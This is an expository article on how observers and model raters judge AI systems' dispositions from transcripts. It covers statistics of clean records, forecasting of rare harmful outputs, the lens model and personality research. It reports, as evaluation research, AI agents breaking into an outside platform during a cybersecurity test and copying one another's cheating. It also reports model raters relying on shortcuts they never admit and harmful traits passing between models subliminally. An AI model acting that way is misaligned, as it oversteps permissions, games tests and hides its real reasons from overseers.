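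The kind of conversation also affects accuracy. Letzring and Human (2014), in *An Examination of Information Quality as a Moderator of Accurate Personality Judgment*, paired 228 participants with strangers. Some pairs discussed their thoughts and feelings, some discussed their behaviour, and others did an activity together. Those in the two discussion groups judged their partners' distinctive traits more accurately than those who shared an activity. The most useful information was what people said about their behaviour, which a written transcript would preserve.

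Several researchers have tested whether readers can judge personality from text alone. Holleran and Mehl had strangers read essays in which people wrote down their thoughts as they occurred, and the readers could judge all five of the standard personality traits to some extent. Gill, Oberlander and Austin used e-mails, from which readers judged extraversion much better than neuroticism. Küfner and colleagues used short stories, and readers were best at judging the writers' openness and agreeableness. The kind of text evidently affects which traits readers can judge. For example, people may write about worries in a private stream of thought that they would leave out of an e-mail to a friend.

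These results should carry over to AI systems only in part. The same life shapes a person's writing style and the rest of their behaviour, so a reader can sometimes use one to predict the other. Developers can train an assistant's style separately from its other behaviour, and a user can change it with one sentence, such as "Be brief and cheerful". If the assistant then writes in a breezy tone, that tone reflects the instruction and gives the reader no reason to expect the assistant to be careless with files.

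Transcripts of AI agents can contain much more than essays, which include only what their authors chose to write. An agent's log may include every file it opened and every command it ran, so a reader can check a claim such as "I ran all the tests" against the commands. For judging honesty, a short transcript with the tool log may be more useful than a long one without it.

### What a clean record rules out

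Suppose an observer reads 1,000 transcripts and finds no case in which the assistant deleted a user's files without permission. If the assistant does so in a proportion *p* of conversations, and the transcripts are independent, the chance that none of *n* transcripts contains a deletion is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, she sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for *p*:

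p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The result is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the true rate were above it, a record with no instances would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The table shows the limit for different numbers of transcripts and what it would mean for an assistant with ten million conversations.

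| Transcripts read, all clean | Upper limit on the rate | Cases the limit allows in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

An observer who finds no file deletions in 1,000 transcripts can reasonably rule out a deletion rate of 1 per cent, but not a rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 deletions in ten million conversations. The 0.3 per cent is an upper limit, and the assistant may never delete a file. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the observer would need about three million transcripts without a deletion.

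The number *n* should include only conversations in which the act was possible. If the assistant had access to users' files in just 20 of the 1,000 sessions, the other 980 provide no evidence about deletion, and the upper limit is 14 per cent of the sessions with file access. Similarly, four break-ins among 481 million transcripts do not show that Claude breaks into real systems about once in 120 million opportunities, because Claude may have had no opportunity in most of those transcripts.

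The limit also depends on the observer recognizing every case she reads. If she would notice only half of them, she has to double the limit.

### When transcripts are not independent

Transcripts are not independent if seeing what happened in one changes what an observer should expect in another. Suppose the 1,000 clean transcripts consist of 20 runs of each of 50 scenarios. If all runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the observer would really have 50 observations, and the upper limit would be about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. For cases in between, survey statisticians calculate an effective sample size:

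n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs of each scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = .2, the 1,000 transcripts give about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 1.4 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because an observer who has seen no failures cannot estimate *ρ* from her own transcripts and has to use a value from similar tests.

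In UK AISI's test, 9 of 43 runs were unsanctioned, a rate of 21 per cent. If the institute had stopped after five runs, it would have had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing no unsanctioned runs. The 43 runs give a useful estimate for that set-up but do little to predict how often the model would misbehave in an ordinary office task. The four break-ins that Anthropic found all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so a sample that excluded those tests would have contained no break-ins, however many other transcripts it included.

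Conversations with real users can also depend on one another. Someone may discover a prompt that gets around an assistant's refusals and post it online, where thousands of people copy it. Agents that share a record of their work can copy misconduct from each other, as they did in Vaid's experiment.

Random sampling solves part of the problem. If an observer draws 1,000 transcripts at random from last month's ten million conversations and finds no failures, the limit of 0.3 per cent holds for that month even if failures came in clusters. It may not hold for the following month, because the developer could update the model or a new prompt could start to circulate.

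### Forecasting from near misses

In a set of transcripts with no failures, the assistant may have come much closer to failing in some conversations than in others, but the transcripts don't show which. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that have not yet occurred. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sending the same query many times. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, she can instead calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly.

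Small probabilities add up. If a model receives *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ* and answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If every query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, then 10,000 queries will produce at least one about 10 per cent of the time, and a million queries almost always will. In practice, a few queries are often far more likely than the rest to produce a bad answer, so the forecast depends mainly on how high the risk is likely to be for the riskiest queries.

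Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern among these worst queries. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Among the highest scores, the threshold that one query in *n* exceeds rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of *n*, as extreme value theory predicts for many kinds of distribution. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

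As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous 0.1 per cent have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores lie on a straight line, it falls by a further third of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

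| Number of queries | Elicitation probability to expect for the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. She could have reported an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, but she would not have known that the first million queries were likely to include one with a 1 in 15 chance of producing a failure.

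Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024, before and after post-training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

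The forecasts assume that the queries after release resemble those in the test. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts his requests breaks this assumption. Each forecast also rests on only ten queries, so a different test set can produce a noticeably different line.

An observer who has only finished transcripts cannot use the method, because each transcript shows whether the model failed once, not how likely it was to fail. She needs access to the model so that she can run the same queries again. Repeating a short question is cheap, but a thousand runs of even one task that takes an agent several hours may cost more than she can afford.

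## Detection and utilization: how observers notice and weigh cues

An observer with the right transcripts can still misjudge the target. Suppose an assistant mentions, in one line of a long report, that it skipped a test. If the observer overlooks the line, detection has failed. If she reads it and concludes that the assistant is careless, utilization may have failed, because assistants that admit to skipping tests could be more reliable than those that never mention it. Psychologists often study these stages with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s.

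### The lens model

In the lens model, an observer judges a target from a set of cues. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with the criterion across targets, and a utilization, which is its correlation with the observer's ratings. An observer is accurate to the extent that she weights cues in proportion to their validity.

Suppose testers measure how often each of many assistants declines borderline requests, and two observers rate the same assistants for caution based on other conversations. A researcher records how often each assistant asks what the information is for and how often it adds a warning, two cues that are unrelated to each other. The figures are invented.

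| Cue | Validity | First observer's use | Second observer's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the information is for | .50 | .05 | −.67 |
| Adds a warning | .25 | .80 | .44 |

The first observer relies almost entirely on warnings, the weaker cue. The second takes a question about the user's purpose as a sign that the assistant is about to help, so she uses the better cue backwards. The lens equation turns these habits into an expected accuracy:

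r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

| Term | Meaning | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_e, predictability | Correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it | .56 | .56 |
| R_s, consistency | Correlation between the observer's ratings and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them | .80 | .80 |
| G, matching | Correlation between those two weighted sums | .50 | −.50 |
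| C, unmodelled agreement | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0 | 0 |
| r_a, accuracy | Correlation between the ratings and the criterion | .22 | −.22 |

The first observer's accuracy is .50 × .56 × .80 = .22. The second observer has the same cues and is equally consistent, but her accuracy is −.22, so a buyer would do better to reverse her ranking. Even an observer with perfect matching and consistency could reach only .56 with these two cues.

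C matters when an observer responds to something the researcher did not list. If the first observer also picks up a valid cue in the assistants' tone, and C is .30 as a result, the equation's second term adds .30 × .83 × .60 = .15, raising her accuracy to .37. This could well happen with model raters, which may respond to patterns in a text that no researcher thought to count.

People usually weigh cues fairly well. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens-model results from 259 sets of conditions, covering almost 320,000 judgements of many kinds. Accuracy averaged .55, matching .81, consistency .80 and predictability .79. Matching averaged .88 when people had two or three cues but only .71 when they had more. A long transcript can contain dozens of cues, so people who read one may weigh them less well.

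Karelaia and Hogarth also found that inconsistency lowers judges' accuracy. A formula that applied each judge's own weights consistently would have averaged .64, compared with .55 for the judges themselves. Similarly, a formula based on the first observer's weights would reach .50 × .56 = .28. A formula based on the second observer's would fall to −.28, because applying a backwards rule more consistently makes it wrong more reliably.

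Samuel Gosling and his colleagues applied the lens model to personality in *A room with a cue* (2002). Observers looked at people's offices or bedrooms and rated the occupants' personalities without meeting them. The researchers recorded each room's physical features and compared the observers' ratings with ratings by the occupants and people who knew them. They could then test whether, for example, observers infer conscientiousness from a tidy room (use) and whether conscientious people really have tidier rooms (validity). Observers tended to agree with one another, were somewhat accurate, and relied on some valid cues. They could also often guess an occupant's sex or race from the room, and part of their accuracy came from then applying stereotypes.

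When a cue's utilization is near zero, the lens model cannot distinguish an observer who missed the cue from one who noticed it and gave it no weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates these cases for language models. It first tests whether a model can identify a cue, such as which of two sources has the better record. It then swaps the two records, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much the model's choice changes. A model may correctly identify the more reliable source but hardly change its decision when the records are swapped. Telling such a model to read more carefully would not help, because it has already noticed the cue.

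### Models that weigh valid cues backwards

With an AI rater, researchers can also look inside the model for information that it doesn't use in its answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this with six open-weight models, before and after post-training. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and whether statements were true. Neither task involves judging dispositions, but they show how a model rater can fail at the utilization stage.

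The hardest texts were chat messages cut to their first 25 words. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict authorship from a model's internal activity. Given one message by an AI and one by a student, a typical probe would correctly identify the AI's message about 83 per cent of the time. The models' own answers were much less accurate. The table shows how often a model favoured the answer "AI" more strongly for the AI's message than for the student's, where guessing gives 50 per cent, and its matching index *G* after post-training. The percentages are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores.

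| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | G after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 31% | −.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 28% | −.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32% | 29% | −.61 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 44% | 30% | −.57 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48% | 61% | +.37 |

(For Apertus and OLMo 2, the last two columns describe the models after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of their post-training.)

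The matching index compares the models' answers with 34 measurable properties of the messages, such as word length and the share of verbs. Together these properties predicted authorship with an *R_e* of .56, or .40 when tested on messages not used to set the weights. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of an AI. But the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages contained more verbs and adverbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests that the models may have an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, but did not test this.

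Post-training sometimes improves models' judgments. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could separate true from false almost perfectly at every stage. Apertus itself ranked only about 27 per cent of pairs correctly before post-training, but practically all of them after fine-tuning. The training data contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none that asked who had written a text.

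A further experiment shows how easily training can shift such a judgement in either direction. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2. The model then ranked about 94 per cent of pairs correctly for newspaper segments but only 34 per cent for chat messages, because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A company that trained a model rater on labelled customer service transcripts could have the same problem with coding sessions, so it should first check the rater against labelled coding transcripts.

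All six models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail differently. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 7 and 14 per cent of their own messages, respectively, as AI-written. Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked between 69 and 90 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the prompt. It therefore had useful information about authorship, and mostly erred by setting too high a threshold for answering "AI". A user could correct that by lowering the threshold, but a model that weighs cues in the wrong direction would have to weigh them differently.

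### Shortcuts that model raters do not mention

A rater can also give weight to information unrelated to the target's behaviour. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two answers to a question or of two stories. They attached invented labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" to one text and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" to the other, then swapped them. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it had the recent date and in 42 when it had the old one. GPT-4o also preferred answers labelled as written by a human expert. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its justifications.

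A larger experiment by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used six models and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives their results for the date labels. A shift of 30 means the model chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when that text had the recent date.

| Model rater | Shift for factual answers | Reasons that mention the date | Shift for stories | Reasons that mention the date |
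|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

When Claude 3 Haiku judged stories, its choices shifted by 71 points, but it never mentioned the date. When judging factual answers, Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date and GPT-4o and Llama never did, but all four models' choices shifted by about the same amount. Getting a rater to acknowledge a shortcut therefore may not stop the rater from using it.

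A factual answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a rater that cannot check the facts might reasonably take the year into account. Using the year is harder to defend for stories. The prompt also made informative reasons less likely, because it asked for a brief explanation after the choice, when the explanation could no longer affect it. All the raters are now old models, and they judged the quality of texts, not the character of their authors.

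Transcripts often contain the assistant's name, and a rater that has read a lot about that assistant may score its reputation instead of its behavior in the transcript. Researchers can test current raters for this by giving them the same transcript under two different names and comparing the scores. If the scores differ, the name caused the difference, whatever reasons the rater gives. Removing names before rating is even better, although the rater may still recognize the assistant by its style.

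### How judges differ

Human judges seem to differ less in how accurately they judge than their targets differ in how accurately they can be judged, but model raters can weigh cues very differently. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) asked ten models to decide 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, based on summaries. They then estimated how much weight the court and each model gave to 45 features, such as delays and access to a lawyer, and compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

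GPT-5.4-mini scored .84 and GPT-5.4 scored .82, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −.06 and GPT-5.4-nano −.21. Neither price nor performance on general benchmarks predicted a model's score, so researchers can't use either to choose a good rater. Models that weighed the features more like the court also reached the court's decision more often.

Instructions helped some of the weak raters. When Weller and Barkett told the models which features the court treated as strong or weak indicators, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose to about .70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's to about .63. But telling models how their own weights differed from the court's lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score from .84 to about .50. In a second task, on historical consumer credit decisions, no instruction raised any model above .21. Karelaia and Hogarth likewise found that people learned best from information about how the cues relate to the outcome.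 For someone rating transcripts, that information would be a list of behaviours that have predicted caution in earlier tests.

Judges with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and 26 models could tell if two people in a 20-second clip already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs did. From text alone, neither a majority vote of the human raters nor the best model did reliably better than chance. With audio, the human majority was right for 64 per cent of pairs and the best model for 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the human majority correctly identified 65 per cent of the familiar pairs and 63 per cent of the strangers, whereas the model correctly identified 40 per cent of the familiar pairs and 94 per cent of the strangers.

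Which judge is better then depends on how common each answer is. If only one pair in ten knew each other, the model would be right 88 per cent of the time and the human majority 63 per cent. If nine in ten did, the model would be right 45 per cent of the time and the human majority 64 per cent. Similarly, if a model rater that looks for deception in transcripts usually answers "honest", it will score well on ordinary transcripts, where lies are rare, but miss most of the lies. A company that relies on such a rater should therefore ask for its accuracy on honest and dishonest transcripts separately.

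### Habits from judging people

Human observers may commit the fundamental attribution error with AI systems too, giving character too much weight and the situation too little. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports a related finding among people who worked with a simulated robot. The robot entered a series of buildings, reported whether each seemed safe, and advised the participant whether to put on protective gear. Its advice followed a fixed script, so participants who worked with the same version got different results only because they made different choices. In one of the two experiments, each participant made 24 such choices and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

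Participants who made more correct choices rated the robot's character more highly. According to the statistical model, a participant who made all 24 choices correctly would rate its benevolence about 0.75 points higher than one who made 18 correctly, and its integrity about 0.5 points higher. Gurney and colleagues connect this result with the fundamental attribution error. But the researchers did not assign results at random, so participants who understood the robot better may have both chosen better and liked it more.

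The result also resembles the halo effect, in which a good or bad general impression influences ratings of specific traits. A reader who likes an assistant's clear, friendly prose may rate the assistant as more honest without having seen any evidence about its honesty. Knowing how a task turned out could have the same effect. If two assistants take the same unauthorized risk with a customer's database, the one that succeeds may seem bold and the other reckless. Researchers can prevent this by removing the outcome from the transcript before anyone rates the decision.

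Observers also assume that certain traits go together. They may expect a courteous, well-organized colleague to be conscientious too, and such guesses about people are often better than chance. Similar guesses about an AI system may fail because training may have broken the links between traits or never created them. If courtesy and honesty are unrelated among assistants, an observer who infers honesty from courtesy will judge honesty no better than chance, even if she judges courtesy perfectly. Her ratings would still look coherent, because she would rate every assistant she considers courteous as honest too.

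Some traits are linked in AI systems, but not always in the ways an observer would guess, as the experiments with insecure code showed. An observer should therefore rely on measurements of AI systems, not her experience of human colleagues, when she infers one trait from another.

Model raters may assume links between traits too, since they learned about personality from text about people. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a study of 33 people, offers weak evidence of this. One model held 20 short conversations with each person, and another rated the person's personality from the transcripts. The second model's conscientiousness ratings grouped more closely with its extraversion ratings than with conscientiousness scores from a standard questionnaire. It may have taken talkative answers as evidence of diligence, but with so few people the pattern could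 also be due to chance.

A researcher can look for halo and assumed links by comparing two correlations. If raters' scores for courtesy and honesty correlate .70 across assistants, while separate and reliable tests of the two behaviours correlate .10, the raters have probably added the connection themselves. If different groups rate courtesy and honesty, no rater can copy one score into the other, but a rater scoring only honesty may still give a courteous assistant a higher score because of its manners.

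### Recognizing a model is not the same as judging it

Some cues identify the model that wrote a text without revealing much about its dispositions. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) wrote a reply. It was right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The assistants differed partly in word choice, but a classifier could often still tell them apart after another model had rewritten, translated or summarized their replies.

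An observer who recognizes an assistant by its style can apply whatever she has heard about it, much as Gosling's observers guessed an occupant's sex and applied a stereotype. Her judgement may be accurate, but it is based on the assistant's reputation, and she has used the transcript only to identify the assistant. If the developer releases a version that has the same style but cheats more readily, she will continue to describe the old version.

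With only five assistants, almost any stylistic habit will correlate with almost any trait by chance. Suppose the two most cautious of the five happen to use the most semicolons. Semicolons would then be a highly valid cue to caution in that set, but there would be no reason to expect the pattern to hold for a sixth assistant. More transcripts from the same five would not expose the problem, because there would still be only five independent cases.

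Researchers can keep observers from inferring a disposition just by recognizing the model if they train different dispositions into copies of the same model. If one copy flatters users and another does not, and both otherwise write alike, recognizing the model doesn't help an observer tell which copy flatters. Researchers should also check that the training has not changed one copy's style in other ways, since an observer could then learn to identify that copy by its style instead of noticing the flattery.

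### Traits that leave nothing to notice

A model's disposition can affect a text in ways that no reader notices. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that broke the required format and trained a second copy of the original model on only the remaining ones. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named owls about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

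Harmful traits could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with obvious bad associations, such as 666. Model raters could not reliably detect the traits in the data. The transfer generally failed unless the two models started from the same or a very similar base, so the trait consisted of slight statistical patterns that had this effect only on a closely related model, not a hidden message that any careful enough reader could decode.

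In the lens model, the numbers were related to the trait, but not through any cue an observer could use, so paying closer attention or weighing the cues better would not help. An observer could still find out about the owls by asking the first model about animals.

### When one act fits several motives

Sometimes an observer notices the important act but still cannot tell which disposition it expresses. In July 2026, many AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's platform. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

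The break-in alone could not have shown which aim the agent had, because an agent with either aim would have had a reason to break in. Later acts can be stronger evidence, with likelihood ratios further from 1. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for a single agent in a similar case.

| What the agent does | If it wants the answers | If it wants the scoring rules | Ratio in favour of the scoring rules |
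|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into the platform | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Then opens the scoring code | 45% | 90% | 2 |
| Then finds a file of answers and leaves it unopened | 10% | 60% | 6 |

An observer who initially considered the two motives equally likely would still consider them equally likely after the break-in. After all three acts, the odds would be 12 to 1 in favour of the scoring rules, a probability of about 92 per cent. This calculation compares only the two motives in the table. An agent might also have joined because others had, as Vaid's agents copied one another's cheating, or it might have believed that the platform was part of the test. Agents in a large group may also have different motives, so a conclusion about the main motive may not hold for each of them.

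A tester could get better evidence of the agents' motive by repeating the test in a sealed environment and giving half of the agents the scoring rules at the start. If those agents attempted far fewer break-ins than the others, the wish to know the rules would be a likely cause. An observer deciding whether to give such agents internet access needs to know only that they broke into a system without permission, but she needs to be right about the motive if she hopes to prevent the next break-in by publishing the scoring rules.

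## Which traits observers can see

An observer can tell from a transcript that an agent committed a break-in without knowing why. Traits differ in how much observers can see of them, because some consist mainly of open behaviour and others mainly of the motives behind it. Funder's model lists the trait itself as one of four things that affect accuracy. A trait's visibility and evaluativeness help determine how easy it is to judge.

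### Two ways in which traits differ

Trait visibility is how much a disposition shows in outward behaviour rather than in hidden thoughts or feelings. Evaluativeness is how strongly people approve or disapprove of a disposition. The two are easy to confuse because many of the traits people most want to detect, such as disloyalty, are both hidden and widely condemned. The table gives an example of each combination for a person and for an AI system.

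| | Weakly evaluative | Strongly evaluative |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Talks a lot; writes long replies | Is rude to waiters; insults users |
| Hidden | Often daydreams; considers several wordings before choosing one | Envies a friend's success; serves an aim that it conceals from users |

Whether a trait shows in outward behavior is a separate question from whether observers have a record of that behavior. An insult is an outward act even if the company deletes the transcript, while a man can hide his envy from a friend who spends all day with him. With AI systems, however, the developer partly decides what counts as outward, for example by choosing whether to show the model's written reasoning. If a model compares several wordings in that reasoning, someone who has only the reply can't see the habit.

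Evaluativeness depends on who is judging. A user locked out of his own shed may resent a cautious assistant, while the company's lawyers may welcome its caution. Connelly and Ones point out that norms also differ between cultures. In North American research, extraversion is the least evaluative of the five standard personality traits, and agreeableness (how kind and cooperative someone is) is among the most. Extraversion is also highly visible. Openness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) are much less visible because they mostly describe thoughts and feelings.

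### What closeness reveals

If some traits are hidden, people who know the target well should judge them more accurately than strangers would. Connelly and Ones could test this because their 263 samples, with a total of 44,178 targets, included observers ranging from strangers to spouses. The table shows the average correlation between one observer's ratings and the target's self-ratings, and the average correlation between two observers' ratings.

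| Trait | Stranger and self | Colleague and self | Friend and self | Relative and self | Two strangers | Two friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .24 | .40 | .48 | .40 | .46 |
| Conscientiousness | .13 | .18 | .38 | .42 | .28 | .37 |
| Openness | .12 | .20 | .37 | .43 | .30 | .43 |
| Emotional stability | .08 | .14 | .33 | .43 | .23 | .38 |
| Agreeableness | .09 | .23 | .29 | .37 | .27 | .34 |

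Extraversion, the most visible trait, has the highest correlation in every column. Strangers can hardly judge emotional stability, but relatives (including spouses) judge it as well as they judge openness.

Connelly and Ones conclude that this improvement depends more on intimacy than on frequent contact. Colleagues may see each other every working day, yet their ratings of emotional stability agree with self-ratings only slightly better than strangers' do. People tell a husband or wife about worries and self-doubt that they seldom mention to a colleague. In the terms of Funder's model, more of the relevant behaviour occurs in front of a close observer.

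Sharing a room seems to help people judge some hidden traits more than others. Roommates' ratings of openness correlated .45 with self-ratings, compared with .12 for people who shared only a house or dormitory. For emotional stability, the figures were .32 and .29. People often choose friends as roommates, so sharing a room may not have caused the difference in openness.

Closeness improved agreement between two observers less for agreeableness than for emotional stability or openness. Two friends agreed better than two strangers by only .07 for agreeableness, compared with .15 for emotional stability and .13 for openness. Agreement with self-ratings supports the same conclusion more weakly. Between strangers and relatives, it rose by .28 for agreeableness, which is more than a minimal gain but less than the .35 for emotional stability.

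Connelly and Ones think agreeableness is hard to judge because of how observers interpret what they see, rather than because people hide their unpleasant side. They estimated how well self-ratings would agree with the average rating from an unlimited number of relatives, and for agreeableness the correlation rose from .50 to .91. If they are right, relatives collectively have plenty of evidence, but each interprets it differently, perhaps depending on how much they like the person.

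The .91 estimate is uncertain, however, because it depends on how well relatives agree with each other, which only five samples measured. For friends, the same calculation gives .60 for agreeableness and .63 for emotional stability, so agreeableness does not stand out. The calculation also assumes that observers disagree only because they notice different things or interpret them differently, but two relatives may have seen different behaviour.

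These results suggest that an observer who wants to learn about a hidden disposition needs a different kind of evidence, such as the assistant's full written reasoning or sessions in which it worked without supervision. Reading another thousand customer service conversations would probably reveal little more about it.

Text may be a poor medium for judging hidden traits. When strangers had only something the target had written or an electronic exchange with the target, two of them agreed at .23 for extraversion but only .11 for openness and .09 for emotional stability. Strangers who saw and heard natural behaviour agreed at .50, .29 and .32. Only three or four samples used text, and all of it came from people. (Openness is also the hardest trait for observers to recognize when researchers plant it in a model.)

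Ratings can be useful even when agreement is low. After correcting for errors in measuring performance, Connelly and Ones estimated that one observer's ratings of openness correlated .22 with job performance, compared with .04 for self-ratings. Observers of a hidden trait can therefore pick up useful information that self-ratings miss.

Agreement also depends on how much people differ in a trait. In a study of self-ratings and ratings by people who knew the target, Mõttus found that agreement was moderately related to a trait's visibility and evaluativeness, but more strongly related to its variance. If nearly everyone is equally punctual, observers have few differences to agree on when they rank people by punctuality. The same problem could arise with AI systems if developers train all their assistants towards the same approved behaviour.

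### A test on 25 models

Researchers had often found that models' answers to personality questionnaires did not match their behaviour, perhaps because the questionnaires were designed for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about things assistants do. In 240 of them, the model rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with a statement such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse". The other 60 described a situation and offered four responses.

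The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each model responded to all 240 statements 30 times in separate conversations. Contreras used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose scores tend to rise and fall together. The analysis produced five groups, containing 100 of the statements in total, and Contreras made each group a scale for one trait. The two halves of the data produced nearly the same groups and nearly the same scores for each model.

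To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users, four for each trait. In one, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for his anniversary dinner and asks for thoughts. In another, a user wants a scene for a thriller in which a character gets a fake driving licence. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving 2,500 replies.

A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, producing 906 sets of ratings, a median of 37 per model. Three model raters (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) each scored every reply except those from its own developer's models. People and model raters used the same five statements. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models and the reliability of the average human rating.

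| Trait | What the raters judged | Self-report and humans | Self-report and model raters | Humans and model raters | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Responds to the user's specific situation | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | Leaves judgement to the user | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | Holds back from engaging fully | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
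| Boldness | Takes an original approach | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | Gives more information than the user asked for | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

Human and model raters agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-descriptions had almost no correlation with the human ratings (.09). Contreras argues that this mismatch cannot be explained by the use of traits borrowed from humans, because the new questions concerned the behaviour of assistants.

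Observers agreed most about guardedness. Human ratings were most reliable for this trait, and the scores that pairs of model raters gave to individual replies had an average correlation of .83. The model raters also agreed fairly well about verbosity (.66) but poorly about deference (.32). Contreras suggests that what counts as deferring depends on unstated conversational norms. If a user has already decided to leave college and the assistant wishes him luck, one rater may see deference and another ordinary politeness.

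Verbosity was the only trait for which self-reports came close to matching the human ratings. The correlation between them was .40, about 71 per cent of the .56 that was the highest to expect given how noisy the ratings were. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, so this figure alone is weak evidence. But when Contreras calculated the correlation separately for each prompt, it was positive for 13 of the 20 and averaged .22, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

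A model's self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the average number of words in its replies. This weak correlation is understandable, because most statements on the verbosity scale are about disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help, and a long answer to a difficult question may contain none of these.

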